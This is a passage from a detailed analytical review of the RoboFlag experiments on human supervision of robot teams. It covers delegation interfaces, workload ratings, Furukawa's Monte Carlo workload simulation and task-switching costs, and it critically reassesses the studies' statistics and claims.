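| All-Superplay | Superplay | All | Restricted | 1 | 1 |
| Select-Waypoint | Waypoint | Operator's choice | Flexible | 2 | 2 |
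| Select-Play | Play | Operator's choice | Flexible | 2 | 2 |
| Select-Superplay | Superplay | Operator's choice | Flexible | 1 | 1 |
| Select-Select | Any of the three | Operator's choice | Flexible | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |

The counts for waypoints cover only the opening orders, because a robot that reaches its waypoint needs a new one. The counts for superplays hold only if the built-in mix is the split the operator wants.

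All-Waypoint sends every robot to the same point, so the operator can rush the red flag or crowd around the blue one but can't do both at once. Nobody would choose it for a real team. Including it makes the restricted interfaces easier to beat as a group, which matters because the main result compares that group with the flexible interfaces.

Three of the four flexible interfaces offer a single kind of command and let the operator choose only how many robots receive it. Only Select-Select lets the operator switch between waypoints, plays and superplays, the freedom that the March study examined. The group did not test an interface that combined a free choice of command with a fixed number of robots. A general advantage for flexible interfaces could therefore come mostly from being able to command robots in groups.

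The meaning of "flexible" also changed between March and September. In the March study, waypoint control was one of the fixed alternatives to combined control, even though operators could select several robots and send them together. Judging by the descriptions, that is the same as Select-Waypoint, which counted as flexible in September. The two experiments therefore don't support quite the same claim, although the conclusions drawn from both favored flexibility.

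### Four robots, then eight

With four robots, operators performed better with the flexible interfaces than with the restricted ones. With eight, they didn't.

Parasuraman and colleagues write in their abstract that the advantage was "eliminated". Furukawa uses the same word in his results section but writes "somewhat reduced" in his abstract. He doesn't report win rates, game times or the number of operators, so his paper doesn't show which description is more accurate.

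"Eliminated" may mean only that the difference was no longer statistically significant, which doesn't show that it disappeared. Suppose the flexible interfaces saved ten seconds per game with four robots and seven seconds with eight, and that each estimate had a standard error of four seconds. The first saving would be significant at the usual 5 percent level and the second would not, but the three-second difference between them could easily be due to chance. To show that the benefit depends on the number of robots, one has to test that difference directly.

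If the benefit did shrink, that is a little surprising. Going by the table, an operator who can command only one robot at a time needs twice as many commands for eight robots as for four, while an operator who can group robots needs no more for eight than for four. Being able to choose how many robots to command at once should therefore help more with the larger team.

Selecting a group also takes time. If the operator has to click on each robot to add it to the group, four robots take four clicks whether they receive one command or four, so grouping saves less time than the smaller number of commands suggests. But this seems unlikely to make grouping less useful for eight robots than for four.

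Squire and colleagues suggested that the extra effort of managing a fully flexible interface cancelled out its benefit at the higher load. An operator using Select-Select with eight robots has more robots to watch and must also decide, each time something goes wrong, which kind of command to use and how many robots to give it to.

A simpler explanation is that each correction matters less in a larger team. In the March study, the group attributed the value of flexibility to the operator's ability to correct a play that was working badly. An operator with time to correct two robots in a game could fix half of a team of four but only a quarter of a team of eight. The benefit of flexible control would then shrink even if operators found the choices no harder.

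The two explanations are difficult to separate because the red team grew along with the blue one. An operator with eight robots had twice as many robots to command and twice as many opponents to track as an operator with four. The group's next experiment used teams of unequal size.

### What the workload ratings can tell

Operators rated their workload significantly higher with eight robots than with four. Their ratings also differed significantly between interfaces, and doubling the team added significantly more workload with some interfaces than with others.

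This last result could mean that flexible interfaces become especially tiring with eight robots, or that the extra workload fell mainly on operators who had to steer everything. The other ratings make the second explanation a serious possibility, because operators reported more workload with the three interfaces that offered only waypoints than with the four that offered only plays or only superplays.

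Both sides of that comparison included restricted and flexible interfaces. Among the waypoint interfaces, Individual-Waypoint and All-Waypoint were restricted and Select-Waypoint was flexible. Among the others, Individual-Play and All-Superplay were restricted, and Select-Play and Select-Superplay were flexible. The clearest difference in workload was therefore between steering robots and delegating to them. Being able to choose how many robots to command doesn't seem to have been a great burden in itself.

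Select-Select belongs to neither set, since it offers everything. Furukawa indicates that its workload was high, particularly with eight robots, which agrees with the March ratings of combined control. The explanation based on the effort of choosing is therefore plausible for Select-Select, but less convincing for the other three flexible interfaces, which offered only one kind of command. The advantage that disappeared with eight robots, however, belonged to the flexible interfaces as a group.

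A later experiment with the same kind of game provides some evidence against the idea that options become harder to manage as the team grows. *Effects of automation and task load on task switching during human supervision* (2010) reports that people supervising four or eight robots took longer to switch to a different action than to repeat the same one. This delay was longer at a higher level of automation, but the number of robots did not affect it.

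If the trouble with eight robots was that switching between kinds of action took longer, the switching delay should have grown with the team. However, that delay covers only part of the work of managing a flexible interface. The operator also has to notice that a robot needs a new order, and with eight robots on a field full of opponents, noticing is probably the harder part.

In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a case where automation that switched itself on helped people when they were busiest. Hilburn and colleagues gave military air traffic controllers a decision aid that worked out good descent paths for aircraft. The controllers' pupils and heart rhythms indicated less workload when the aid came on only in heavy traffic, above a certain density, than when it was always on or came on only in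 light traffic.

The RoboFlag operators, who had to make that decision themselves, lost their advantage at the higher load. But the aid took over a separate task, as in the experiment with the target-identifying software, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### A simulated operator

Furukawa tried to test the group's explanation with a computer model of the operator's workload. A designer who breaks the operator's work into small steps, and knows roughly how long each step takes and how demanding it is, can simulate a person using each interface and add up the demand. The designer can then try many combinations of robots, interfaces and operators without recruiting people for another experiment.

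The model is a task network, which is a flowchart of the operator's mental and physical tasks. Furukawa identified these tasks by analyzing the experimental data and arranged them around his three steps of recognition, decision and operation. He made each task small enough that he could reasonably treat its demands on the operator as constant throughout.

The time for each task is drawn at random from a bell curve with the negative values cut off. Each task also has scores for how heavily it draws on five resources: vision, hearing, thought, movement and speech. This division follows a model by Wickens and Yeh, and the scores came from an existing database. Picking out a robot on the screen, for instance, would score on vision and movement, and hardly at all on hearing.

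At each moment, the program adds up the scores for whatever the simulated operator is doing. It then sums these totals over the game to get what Furukawa calls time-integrated workload. For example, a decision that scores 4 for vision and 5 for thought adds (4 + 5) × 2 = 18 to the workload if it takes two seconds, and 27 if it takes three. A slower decision therefore increases the workload even if it is no more demanding from second to second.

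Furukawa ran the model 1,000 times for each of the eight interfaces with teams of four robots, and another 1,000 times for each with teams of eight. The 16,000 simulated games amount to about eleven days of continuous play. Because the model uses random draws, a single run may not be typical, so Furukawa averaged the results, an approach known as the Monte Carlo method.

Every simulated game lasted 60 seconds, so the workload totals are comparable even though workload accumulates over time. The real games varied greatly in length, and operators gave one rating for each whole game, however long it had been.

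### The assumptions that tell the interfaces apart

Two assumptions make the model behave differently from one condition to the next. One concerns how often the operator has to step in and change what the robots are doing. Furukawa assumed that this would happen most with waypoints, less with plays, and least with superplays. He also assumed that it would happen more with eight robots, because the operator would be under more time pressure. These are the probabilities he chose:

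| Kind of command | All robots, team of four | All robots, team of eight | Chosen number, team of four | Chosen number, team of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Play | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Superplay | 0.0375 | 0.75 (probably 0.075) | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Almost all the values in the table follow a few simple rules. The probability halves with each step from waypoint to play to superplay, and doubles when the team doubles in size. It is a quarter lower when every command goes to the whole team than when the operator chooses the number of robots. Furukawa labels the values as assumptions, which fits, since measured values would be unlikely to follow such simple rules.

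The 0.75 is almost certainly a misprint for 0.075, which is twice 0.0375 and half the 0.15 above it. The mistake is probably in the printed table and not in the simulation, because Furukawa reports that the simulated workload for All-Superplay came out far too low, which would be odd if the simulated operator had to step in three times out of four.

The table has no values for interfaces that command one robot at a time, although two of the eight worked that way. It includes values for giving the whole team the same play, which none of the eight offered.

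Suppose that the simulated operator checks the field 20 times in a one-minute game and that the probability of stepping in applies to each check. With waypoints for a chosen number of robots, the operator steps in four times on average with four robots and eight times with eight. With superplays, the averages are one and two. Doubling the team therefore adds four interventions with the waypoint interface but only one with the superplay interface. The number of robots and the interface interact in the simulated workload because Furukawa doubled probabilities that already differed between the interfaces.

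Furukawa also assumes that decisions take longer when the operator has more alternatives. In Select-Select, the operator chooses between a waypoint, a play and a superplay, then chooses the number of robots, and then carries out the plan. With the other interfaces, the operator skips at least one of these choices.

The two assumptions reinforce each other because each intervention includes a decision. Suppose that having three kinds of command to choose from adds one second to every decision. An operator who intervenes twice in a game spends two extra seconds choosing, and one who intervenes four times spends four. The extra time doubles along with the team, even though no single choice is harder.

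This version of the group's explanation is clearer than the verbal one. "Greater workload demand imposed by full flexibility" could mean that each choice is harder with eight robots or that the operator has to make more choices. In 2010, switching took no longer with eight robots than with four, which is evidence against the first meaning but not the second.

### How well the simulation matched the ratings

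The simulated workload was higher with eight robots than with four. Except for All-Waypoint, the waypoint interfaces had a higher workload than those with plays. Select-Select had a high workload, especially with eight robots. Furukawa found that these results closely paralleled the operators' ratings, and the abstract by Parasuraman and colleagues describes their computational analysis in nearly the same words.

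The main mismatch was that the simulation estimated a much lower workload than the operators did for All-Waypoint and All-Superplay, the two interfaces that always command the whole team. Furukawa suspected that the cause was the lower probabilities he had given these interfaces. When he reran the simulation for both with the probabilities for commanding a chosen number of robots, the results moved closer to the operators' ratings. He took this as a sign that the need to intervene may not depend on how many robots a command covers.

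That reading is possible, but the simulated workload was too low, so almost any change that raised it would have improved the match. Furukawa could also have given these operators longer decision times, which would be reasonable because someone who has to commit the whole team with every click has good reason to hesitate.

People may also have found these interfaces demanding in ways that their ratings would reflect but a model that adds up the demands of the tasks performed would not. For example, an operator with All-Waypoint who sees a red robot heading for the blue flag can respond only by calling back every blue robot, including the one about to reach the red flag. The operator may give few commands in such a game and still find it exhausting.

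It is also unclear what counts as an intervention with these interfaces. Furukawa's example is an operator who reassigns some of the robots after giving the whole team a superplay. Operators can't do that with All-Superplay, where every command goes to the whole team. They may well need to intervene as much as with the flexible interfaces, as the second run suggests, but they have fewer ways to do so.

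### How much the match is worth

Most of the agreement reflects what Furukawa assumed at the start. He assumed that operators would step in more often with eight robots, and the modeled workload was higher with eight robots. He assumed that waypoints would need more intervention than plays, and the waypoint interfaces generally had a higher workload. He also assumed that more options would slow decisions, and the interface with the most options had a high workload. Opposite results would most likely have meant a mistake in the program.

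The simulation was still informative, because its assumptions settle the direction of each effect but not which effect is larger. If slower decisions had added very little compared with steering, Select-Select would have come out close to the interfaces with plays alone, and the model would have counted against the group's explanation. The model's failure with All-Waypoint and All-Superplay also shows that it could be wrong in a way Furukawa could detect. He established that the explanation is coherent and that, with plausible-looking numbers, it produces roughly the right pattern.

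Furukawa reports that the number of robots had a significant effect on simulated workload, F(1, 15996) = 60.297, p < .001. In an experiment with people, a result like this would mean that the difference was very unlikely to come from chance variation in who took part and how their games went. In the simulation, Furukawa had built in the difference himself by doubling the probabilities, so the test could only show that he had run the program often enough to detect it.

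For a given effect, F grows roughly in proportion to the number of runs. With 10 runs per condition instead of 1,000, F would have been about 0.6, far from significant, and with 100,000 it would have been about 6,000. Additional runs give a more precise average for the simulated operator, but no more information about people playing RoboFlag.

The same F value also implies that the effect was small. The number of robots accounts for only about 0.4 percent of the variation in the simulated totals. A randomly chosen simulated game with eight robots would have a higher workload than a randomly chosen one with four only about 53 percent of the time. This comparison slightly understates the effect, because some of the remaining variation comes from differences between interfaces, but 53 percent is very close to chance.

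The real operators, by contrast, reported significantly more workload with eight robots. If their ratings had varied from game to game as much as the simulated totals did, the experiment would have needed about two thousand games, roughly five times as many as in March, for a good chance of detecting a difference as small as the simulated one. The simulated effect of doubling the team was therefore probably too weak, though it was in the right direction.

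Furukawa compared the simulation with the ratings by placing their charts side by side, without calculating a measure of fit. The simulation and the ratings use different scales, so only their patterns across conditions can match. "Closely paralleled" fairly describes the similar patterns, but a reader might think it means the model predicted how tired people would be.

The model also does not cover the result it was meant to explain, because it outputs only workload, not wins, losses or mission times. It can support the claim that Select-Select is more demanding with eight robots, but it remains an assumption that this demand caused the lost advantage in performance. High workload and good performance can go together, as they did with combined control in March.

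Furukawa writes that the results "may suggest the validity" of the explanation, admits that the fidelity of the model is not high, and recommends the method for the early stages of design. These modest claims seem about right. Before building anything, a designer considering a fourth kind of command could use such a model to estimate how much extra deciding it would involve.

Designers could also use the model to decide when the software should take over. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* lists models of the operator among the methods for triggering automation. With this method, the system steps in at the points in a mission where the model predicts that the operator will do badly. The method is weak because it treats all operators alike. Furukawa's simulated operator would have the same problem, since a practiced player with settled habits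 would decide faster than the model allows.

Furukawa could have tested the model more fairly with data the group already had from the March study, which included workload ratings for six robots and used three interfaces that closely resemble Select-Waypoint, Select-Play and Select-Select without the superplays. He could have fixed the probabilities and decision times using the September data, taken values halfway between those for four and eight robots, and checked whether the model predicted the March ratings.

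Furukawa's model would probably have predicted the high workload of combined control. It could not have reproduced the reversed order of waypoints and plays against the mixed red team, though that reversal may have been chance. His conditions differ only in the interface and the number of robots, so his simulated operator has the same workload whatever the red team is trying to do.

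## Unequal teams and the time cost of changing strategy, 2005 to 2006

The group next made the teams unequal to separate the burden of extra robots from that of extra opponents. In an experiment for the 2005 meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, 12 operators commanded either more or fewer robots than the red team had, through either a flexible or a restricted interface.

### Playing with more or fewer robots

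Flexibility should matter most to an operator who is short of robots. If four blue robots face six red ones and three of the red robots cross the center line, a mixed superplay that splits the blue team evenly leaves two guards against three attackers. An operator whose interface always commands the whole team can only switch every robot to another superplay, perhaps giving up the attack on the red flag, while one who can choose the number of robots can call back just one. With eight blue robots, the same superplay would put four guards against the three attackers, and the operator could keep it running.

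But the outnumbered operator also has the least time to choose. An unguarded attacker reaches the flag within seconds, and deciding which kind of command to give, and to how many robots, uses up some of that time. So one could argue for either result beforehand.

Unequal teams still make some results hard to explain. If the red team stays at six and the blue team grows from four to eight, the operator has more robots to command but also an easier game. If flexibility then helps less with eight robots, the choices may have become a burden, or the game may have become too easy for any interface to help much. Separating these explanations takes at least four pairings: four against four, four against eight, eight against four and eight against eight.

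It also takes more people. Even if all 12 operators played under both of two conditions, the average difference between conditions would have to be about 0.9 times the standard deviation of that difference across operators to have an 80 percent chance of being detected. Testing whether the benefit of flexibility depends on the odds means comparing two such differences, which is noisier still.

### Nine hundred games against a mixed team

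Squire and Parasuraman then worked with Greg Trafton, a cognitive scientist at the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory, on an experiment that they presented in 2006 as *Human Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*. Twelve operators commanded four, six or eight robots against a red team that always had six robots and followed the mixed script. They used five interfaces, ranging from waypoints only or plays only to a full choice of commands. Each operator played five games with each of the 15 combinations of interface and team size, for 75 games per operator and 900 in all.

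The mixed script suits a study of changing strategy because the operator has to defend against some red robots and get past others in the same game. An operator facing a purely defensive team could attack for the whole game.

Missions lasted longer with the plays-only interfaces than with the waypoint-only ones. Operators in March 2004 had shown the same pattern, so it was probably not peculiar to those nine people. It may still depend on the particular plays, if the 2006 operators had much the same ones as the 2004 operators.

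Full choice also shortened missions, but the gain was only marginally significant, narrowly missing the 5 percent level. Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman had more operators than in March 2004 and more than twice as many games, but still found no clear advantage for full choice.

Mission time doesn't show where the operators lost or gained their seconds. For that, the researchers looked at how long individual commands took.

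### Why a few seconds per command matter

The interest in switching came partly from work on how many robots one person can manage. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, start from two quantities. Neglect time is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring it back up. The number of robots one person can handle, which they call fanout, is roughly:

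fanout = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

A few extra seconds per interaction can reduce the number of robots one person can manage, called the fanout. If a robot can be left alone for 20 seconds and then needs five seconds of attention, the fanout is 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5. If the operator also needs four seconds on each return to work out what the robot has been doing, the interaction takes nine seconds and the fanout falls to about 3.2, so the operator can manage only three robots.

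To estimate these times, Crandall and colleagues had 40 students guide a simulated robot through mazes. The students steered with a joystick, told the robot what to do at the next intersection, or gave it a series of waypoints to follow. Arithmetic problems and a second robot took their attention off the first robot for set periods. After 30 seconds without attention, a robot following waypoints still performed at about 40 percent of capacity, while robots controlled by the other two methods had dropped to around zero.

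They call the last method scripted, which may explain why Crandall and Goodrich's earlier finding on scripts seems to conflict with the 2004 RoboFlag results. If the earlier study used the same kind of script, its operators' task was closer to RoboFlag's waypoint control than to calling a play.

The formula treats robots as independent, meaning that none can do another's job or affect how well another does. RoboFlag robots can do both. Crandall and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem when 24 people guided teams of three robots to goals that any of the robots could collect. Predictions from single-robot data were mostly close, but in complex mazes, teams that relied on turn-by-turn instructions finished much sooner than predicted because operators spread the robots over different regions and waited for a goal to appear near one of them. A RoboFlag operator who leaves two robots circling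 the flag does much the same.

Crandall and colleagues also saw a switch cost in their data, which they estimated as the time before a robot's performance began to rise after the operator came back to it. That interval includes the robot's own delay in responding, so it doesn't isolate the operator's part of the delay. They warned that the estimate "may not always be accurate" and left the subject to later work. Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman took it up, but they timed RoboFlag operators changing between attacking and defending, possibly with the same robot, whereas Crandall's operators moved their attention from one robot to another.

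### How the researchers measured a switch

Psychologists have long studied task switching with simple tasks on a screen. People respond more slowly and make more errors just after changing tasks than when repeating one, and both effects shrink if they can prepare. To apply this to a game, the researchers classified each of the operator's commands as attack or defense, and counted it as a repeat if it was the same type as the previous command and a switch otherwise.

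In their paper's example of six commands, switches take 2.3 seconds on average and repeats take 1.0 second, so the switch cost is 2.3 − 1.0 = 1.3 seconds. The number of switches and repeats depends on the order of the commands. For example, the order attack, attack, defend, defend, attack, attack has two switches and three repeats, since the first command counts as neither.

The subtraction is meant to remove the time common to both kinds of command, such as finding a robot on the screen and clicking on it. The remainder should be the time the operator takes to change plans. In a laboratory, the experimenter shows a signal and times the response, but RoboFlag has no such signal. The measured time therefore presumably runs from the previous command and includes any time the operator spent watching.

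### How much of the time is mouse movement

Switching could also take longer for a dull reason. The blue flag and the red flag are far apart, so an operator who changes from attack to defense may have to move the mouse farther. The researchers checked this with Fitts's law, which predicts how long a person takes to move to a target from its distance and size. The version they needed is the one that MacKenzie (1992), in *Movement Time Prediction in Human-Computer Interfaces*, recommends:

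movement time = a + b × log₂(A/W + 1)

A is the distance to the target, W is its width, and a and b are constants measured separately for each device. The logarithm gives the difficulty of the movement in bits. For pointing with a mouse, MacKenzie uses 230 milliseconds for a and 166 milliseconds per bit for b. Moving 14 centimeters to an icon 2 centimeters wide has a difficulty of log₂(8) = 3 bits and should take 230 + 166 × 3 = 728 milliseconds.

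The 2006 paper has 2A/W where MacKenzie has A/W, probably a leftover from Fitts's 1954 formula. The paper's predicted times, 0.43 and 0.81 seconds, agree with MacKenzie's version, so the error did not affect them. With MacKenzie's constants, 0.43 seconds corresponds to a target a little over one target-width away, and 0.81 seconds to one about ten widths away.

The longer movement therefore takes only 0.38 seconds more than the shorter one, too little to explain differences of several seconds. The mouse studies that MacKenzie lists found slopes from 83 to 430 milliseconds per bit, but even at 430 the longer movement would take just under a second more.

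The check is less reliable if a single command takes several mouse movements. To give four robots a play, an operator may have to click on each robot and then on the button. If each robot takes 0.43 seconds and the button 0.81, the mouse movement alone takes about 2.5 seconds for four robots and 4.3 seconds for eight. Sending one robot to a waypoint takes only two clicks. The number of clicks, unlike the distance between them, could therefore account for a good part of a difference between interfaces.

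MacKenzie adds that the law can predict how long a whole task takes only if mental preparation time is negligible or already known. In RoboFlag it is neither. Subtracting the predicted movement time leaves the time the operator spends looking, thinking, waiting and hesitating, as well as any time due to the change of strategy.

### Two and a half seconds by hand, six and a half with plays

Switches took 2.47 seconds on average with manual control, 4.40 seconds with full choice and 6.55 seconds with plays only. Operators seem to be slower to change strategy when automation is running the robots, perhaps because they have to work out what the robots are doing before redirecting them. This would fit the 2004 ratings, in which operators with plays felt less well informed than those who steered everything.

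These figures are switch times, however, and the switch cost is the switch time minus the time for a repeat. If operators who had only plays also repeated commands slowly, the interfaces differ less in switch cost than 2.47 and 6.55 suggest.

A bigger problem is that the researchers defined attack and defense differently for waypoints and plays. A waypoint command was classified by where the operator clicked, and a play by which one the operator chose. An operator with only waypoints might settle on two guards and four attackers and keep all six moving. Clicking on a guard's position, then an attacker's, then the other guard's would count as two switches, although the plan never changed. With plays, the same operator would assign circle defense to two robots and circle offense to four, and would not produce another switch until the plan changed.

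Classifying commands as attack or defense by click location can also misidentify their purpose. Bringing the red flag home is the most important attacking move, but it requires clicking on the blue side of the field. If the dividing line was the center of the field, that move counted as defense, and so would sending a robot home for fuel during an attack.

Both problems probably make waypoint switches look quick. Some waypoint switches are changes of strategy, but many are an operator's routine alternation between robots, which takes little thought. A switch between plays is more likely to be a decision about what the team should do, so comparing 2.47 with 6.55 seconds partly compares routine clicks with decisions.

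One play can also replace a series of waypoints. If each repeat takes 1.0 second, as in the worked example, an operator who switches by waypoint in 2.47 seconds and then makes four more clicks spends 6.47 seconds, about the same as the 6.55 seconds for one play. A play that replaces more clicks than that saves time despite the slower switch.

The same long interval may also include a lot of waiting. An operator whose robots are all busy with plays has no reason to give a command until something goes wrong. If a red robot breaks through eight seconds after the last command and the operator reacts in one second, the interval between commands is nine seconds, even though the operator was quick. With waypoints, the robots keep running out of orders, so the operator keeps giving new ones and the intervals stay short.

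Researchers could measure how quickly operators adapt by timing their responses from an event on the field, such as a red robot coming into view near the blue flag. This requires a record of what was on the screen at each moment, which a computer game can easily keep.

The fanout formula gives a rough way to weigh the slower switch with plays against the operator time that plays free up. A switch with plays takes 6.55 ÷ 2.47, or about 2.7 times, as long as a switch by hand. If that ratio holds for interactions in general, a play must run well without attention for about 2.7 times as long as a waypoint for the operator to manage the same number of robots. A play such as circle defense could easily do so because it never ends. An attacking play that drives into a waiting defender might not run well for even as long as a well-placed waypoint.

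### Did the choice itself take time?

Strategy switches took about two seconds less with full choice than with plays only. The group had blamed the lost benefit at eight robots on the effort of managing a fully flexible interface, but if that effort were large, one would expect switches to take longest with full choice, where the operator has the most to decide.

Operators with full choice could switch by waypoint or by play, so their average may be a mixture of the times for the two methods. If each method took them as long as it took operators who had only that method, making 47 percent of switches by play and 53 percent by waypoint would give exactly 4.40 seconds, with no extra time for choosing. If they made only 30 percent of their switches by play, the mixture would average about 3.7 seconds, and the remaining 0.7 seconds per switch might be due to having a choice. Without the actual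 proportions, the extra time could be anywhere from zero to almost two seconds per switch.

Even the upper limit is smaller than the four-second difference between plays only and manual control. In this experiment, the controls operators used to switch mattered more than how many options they had. This fits poorly with the group's explanation but doesn't refute it, because much of the burden of a flexible interface may fall between switches, while the operator is deciding whether to change anything.

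### The 2010 follow-up

Squire and Parasuraman studied task switching again in *Effects of automation and task load on task switching during human supervision*, published in *Ergonomics* in 2010. They simplified the comparison to two levels of automation and teams of four or eight robots, and let participants choose when to switch between actions. Switches were slower with more automation, as in 2006, but took no longer with eight robots than with four.

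Repeating the automation result in a second experiment makes it unlikely that chance produced it in 2006. The repetition helps less with interpreting the result, because plays still keep robots busy longer than waypoints do, and a long gap before a switch could mean either that the operator was thinking slowly or that the operator had nothing to do.

Subtracting the repeat times solves this problem only if waiting adds the same number of seconds to both kinds of command. If more automation instead doubled every interval, repeats would go from 1.0 to 2.0 seconds and switches from 2.3 to 4.6. The switch cost would rise from 1.3 to 2.6 seconds, even though switches would still take 2.3 times as long as repeats. Checking whether switches slow down by a larger factor than repeats would guard against this.

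The result for team size is more informative. If switching took longer with each additional robot, interaction time would rise with team size, and an operator would reach capacity with fewer robots than the fanout formula implies. Squire and Parasuraman found no sign that switching time increased between four and eight robots. They could have missed a small increase, but doubling the team should have revealed a serious problem.

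They concluded that designers should consider the level of automation and the operator's actions as well as the number of vehicles a person can supervise. This advice is sensible under either interpretation of the switch times. If operators change course slowly when plays are running, the interface should show what each robot is about to do. If they only wait longer between commands, the interface should alert them when they have waited too long.

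### Switches that operators choose

Operators in both experiments decided for themselves when to switch, and results from a different kind of task suggest that this may matter. *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots* (Lewis, Chien and colleagues, 2014) reanalyzed two experiments in which people supervised simulated search-and-rescue robots. The operators had to find victims on the robots' cameras, mark them on a map, and free any robot that got stuck.

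In the first experiment, with six robots, one display listed all the stuck robots and let the operator pick which to fix. Another showed them one at a time, in the order they had got stuck. All the failures were equally hard to fix, so the order should not have mattered. Even so, operators who could pick were quicker to mark the victims they saw, though they searched no more ground and found no more victims.

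The second experiment used eight robots and failures of varying difficulty. A third display presented the quickest repair first, which queuing theory shows is the order that completes the most jobs. Operators with this display fixed about as many robots as those who chose the order themselves, and both groups fixed more than operators who had to take failures in order of arrival. But the operators who chose for themselves missed the most victims and reported the most frustration.

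Lewis and colleagues had two explanations for why the displays that dictated the next robot did poorly. People may switch less efficiently when the decision to switch isn't their own, or the dictated robot may be far from the previous one, so the operator has to learn a new part of the building. They tested the second explanation by measuring the distance between each robot an operator selected and the one before it. In the first experiment, the average distance was almost the same for operators who picked their robots (23.1) and those who took them in order (22.7). The distances did not differ significantly in the second experiment either.

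The first explanation therefore remains possible but unproved, since nobody measured the effect of choice directly. If it is right, the RoboFlag switch times are for the easier kind of switch, which operators make when they are ready. An adaptive system that took a robot off its play and handed it back to the operator during an attack could cause a delay of more than 6.55 seconds, and neither RoboFlag experiment provides a way to estimate how much more.

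## Did flexible control help mainly against unpredictable opponents?

Parasuraman and colleagues' wording could lead readers to conclude that flexible control in the RoboFlag experiments helped mainly against unpredictable opponents. In the abstract of their journal article, they write that the delegation interface brought more wins and shorter missions when the opponent's posture was "unpredictably offensive or defensive".

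The word "when" is ambiguous here. It may only describe the setting, in which operators faced unpredictable opponents and the interface helped. Or it may set a limit, so that the interface would have helped less, or not at all, against predictable ones. Designers would care more about the limit, because it would help them decide where flexible control is worth its extra workload. But researchers can only establish a limit by testing the interface against both predictable and unpredictable opponents.

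### What an operator may fail to predict

Before a game starts, the operator may not know the red team's posture, which matters most for the opening orders. Any blue robots left behind as guards are wasted if red stays home, but sending all six forward leaves the flag open if red attacks with all its robots. An operator who doesn't know red's posture has to hedge at first and adjust later.

But an operator who has only plays can make this correction too, by switching the guards from circle defense to circle offense once it is clear that no opponents are attacking. Not knowing the opponent's posture is therefore a weaker reason for combined control than it first appears.

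During a game, the operator may also fail to predict what individual red robots will do, such as which side of an obstacle an attacker will take. This probably happens most often with the mixed script, because red robots attack and defend at the same time. The kind of command should matter more in these situations, since a play can respond only in the ways its programmer wrote, while an operator using waypoints can improvise.

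Even these surprises must have worn off somewhat. In 2004 the red team had three scripts, and each operator faced each script 18 times, including practice. A script that used a new attack every time would have been a harder test of improvisation.

Finally, neither kind of command by itself reveals red robots that no blue robot is close enough to see, though the operator can use waypoints to post a lookout.

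Squire, Galster and Parasuraman use "unpredictability" to describe the behavior of the operator's own robots, not the opponents. They expected operators to take manual control partly to reduce it. An operator might want to take over a robot that wanders about while running a play even if the red team never moved.

The table below shows which relevant factors each experiment varied. The last row covers Squire and Parasuraman's follow-up, *Effects of automation and task load on task switching during human supervision*.

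| Experiment | Interface or level of automation | Red team's posture | Visual range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | No, combined control throughout | Yes | Yes |
| March 2004 | Yes | Yes | No |
| September 2004 | Yes | No | No |
| 2005, unequal teams | Yes | No | No |
| 2006 | Yes | No, always mixed | No |
| 2010 | Yes | No | No |

Of these factors, only visual range directly changes how much the operator can know. Changing the posture from offensive to defensive gives the operator a different opponent, but not necessarily a less predictable one. The group varied visual range only in 2003, when everyone had the same interface, so no RoboFlag experiment in the table tests whether flexible control helps more when enemies are harder to see.

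### The comparison that would settle it

To show that flexible control helps mainly against unpredictable opponents, an experiment has to find a larger advantage against them than against predictable ones. Statisticians call this difference an interaction, meaning here that the effect of the interface depends on the opponent.

Suppose experimenters announce the red team's posture before each game in one half of an experiment and keep it secret in the other half. This table shows invented average mission times in seconds, and every game ends in a win.

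| Invented case | Announced: plays only | Announced: combined | Saving | Secret: plays only | Secret: combined | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 10 | 75 | 65 | 10 |
| B | 60 | 57 | 3 | 75 | 65 | 10 |
| C | 60 | 45 | 15 | 75 | 65 | 10 |

The quantity of interest is the difference between the two savings:

interaction = saving with the posture secret − saving with the posture announced

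This is 0 in case A, 7 seconds in case B and −5 seconds in case C. Flexible control helps equally against both kinds of opponent in A, mainly against unpredictable ones in B, and mainly against predictable ones in C. An experimenter who ran only the half with secret postures would get 75 and 65 seconds in all three cases and could not tell them apart.

The March 2004 experiment tested only unpredictable opponents, because the red team's posture varied at random within each block of games. Operators knew the posture beforehand only in their practice games. Those were their first games against an opponent, so inexperience would have affected the times far more than knowing the posture.

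### Posture as a substitute for predictability

The nearest available test is whether the advantage of combined control depended on red's posture. For mission time, the 2004 analysis found no significant interaction between interface and posture, which is slight evidence against the claim.

It is hard to say which opponent posture was the unpredictable one. The mixed script is the natural candidate because it was harder to predict, but it was no harder to beat than the offensive one.

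The defensive team is arguably the most predictable, since it never comes for the flag. It also never wins, so no interface could improve the operators' record against it. This ceiling can create a meaningless interaction between interface and opponent. If combined control had raised the win rate against the attacking teams from 75 to 85 percent, the rate against the defensive team would still have been 100 percent, and flexibility would have appeared to help only against attackers. In fact, the interface made no significant difference to wins against any team.

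Mission time has no such ceiling, but average game length differed so much between postures that it is hard to say what an equal advantage would look like. Averaged over postures, games with combined control were about 19 seconds, or 27 percent, shorter than games with plays only. If the reduction was 27 percent against every opponent, combined control would have saved about 34 seconds against the defensive team, which did the least, but only 13 against the mixed team and 10 against the offensive team.

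If combined control instead saved 19 seconds against every opponent, the relative gain would have been largest against the offensive team, whose games averaged only about 32 seconds. Either pattern could be reported as an interaction or as the lack of one, depending on whether the researcher used seconds or percentages. Anyone testing the claim about unpredictable opponents should therefore choose the scale before looking at the results.

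The test was also weak. Average times varied much more against the defensive team (a standard error of 6.44 seconds) than against the mixed team (1.79 seconds), and an ordinary analysis of variance pools the noise from all conditions. If combined control had saved an extra four seconds against the mixed team, a large gain in a 39-second game, the noise from the long defensive games could easily have hidden it.

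### Games in which the posture never changed

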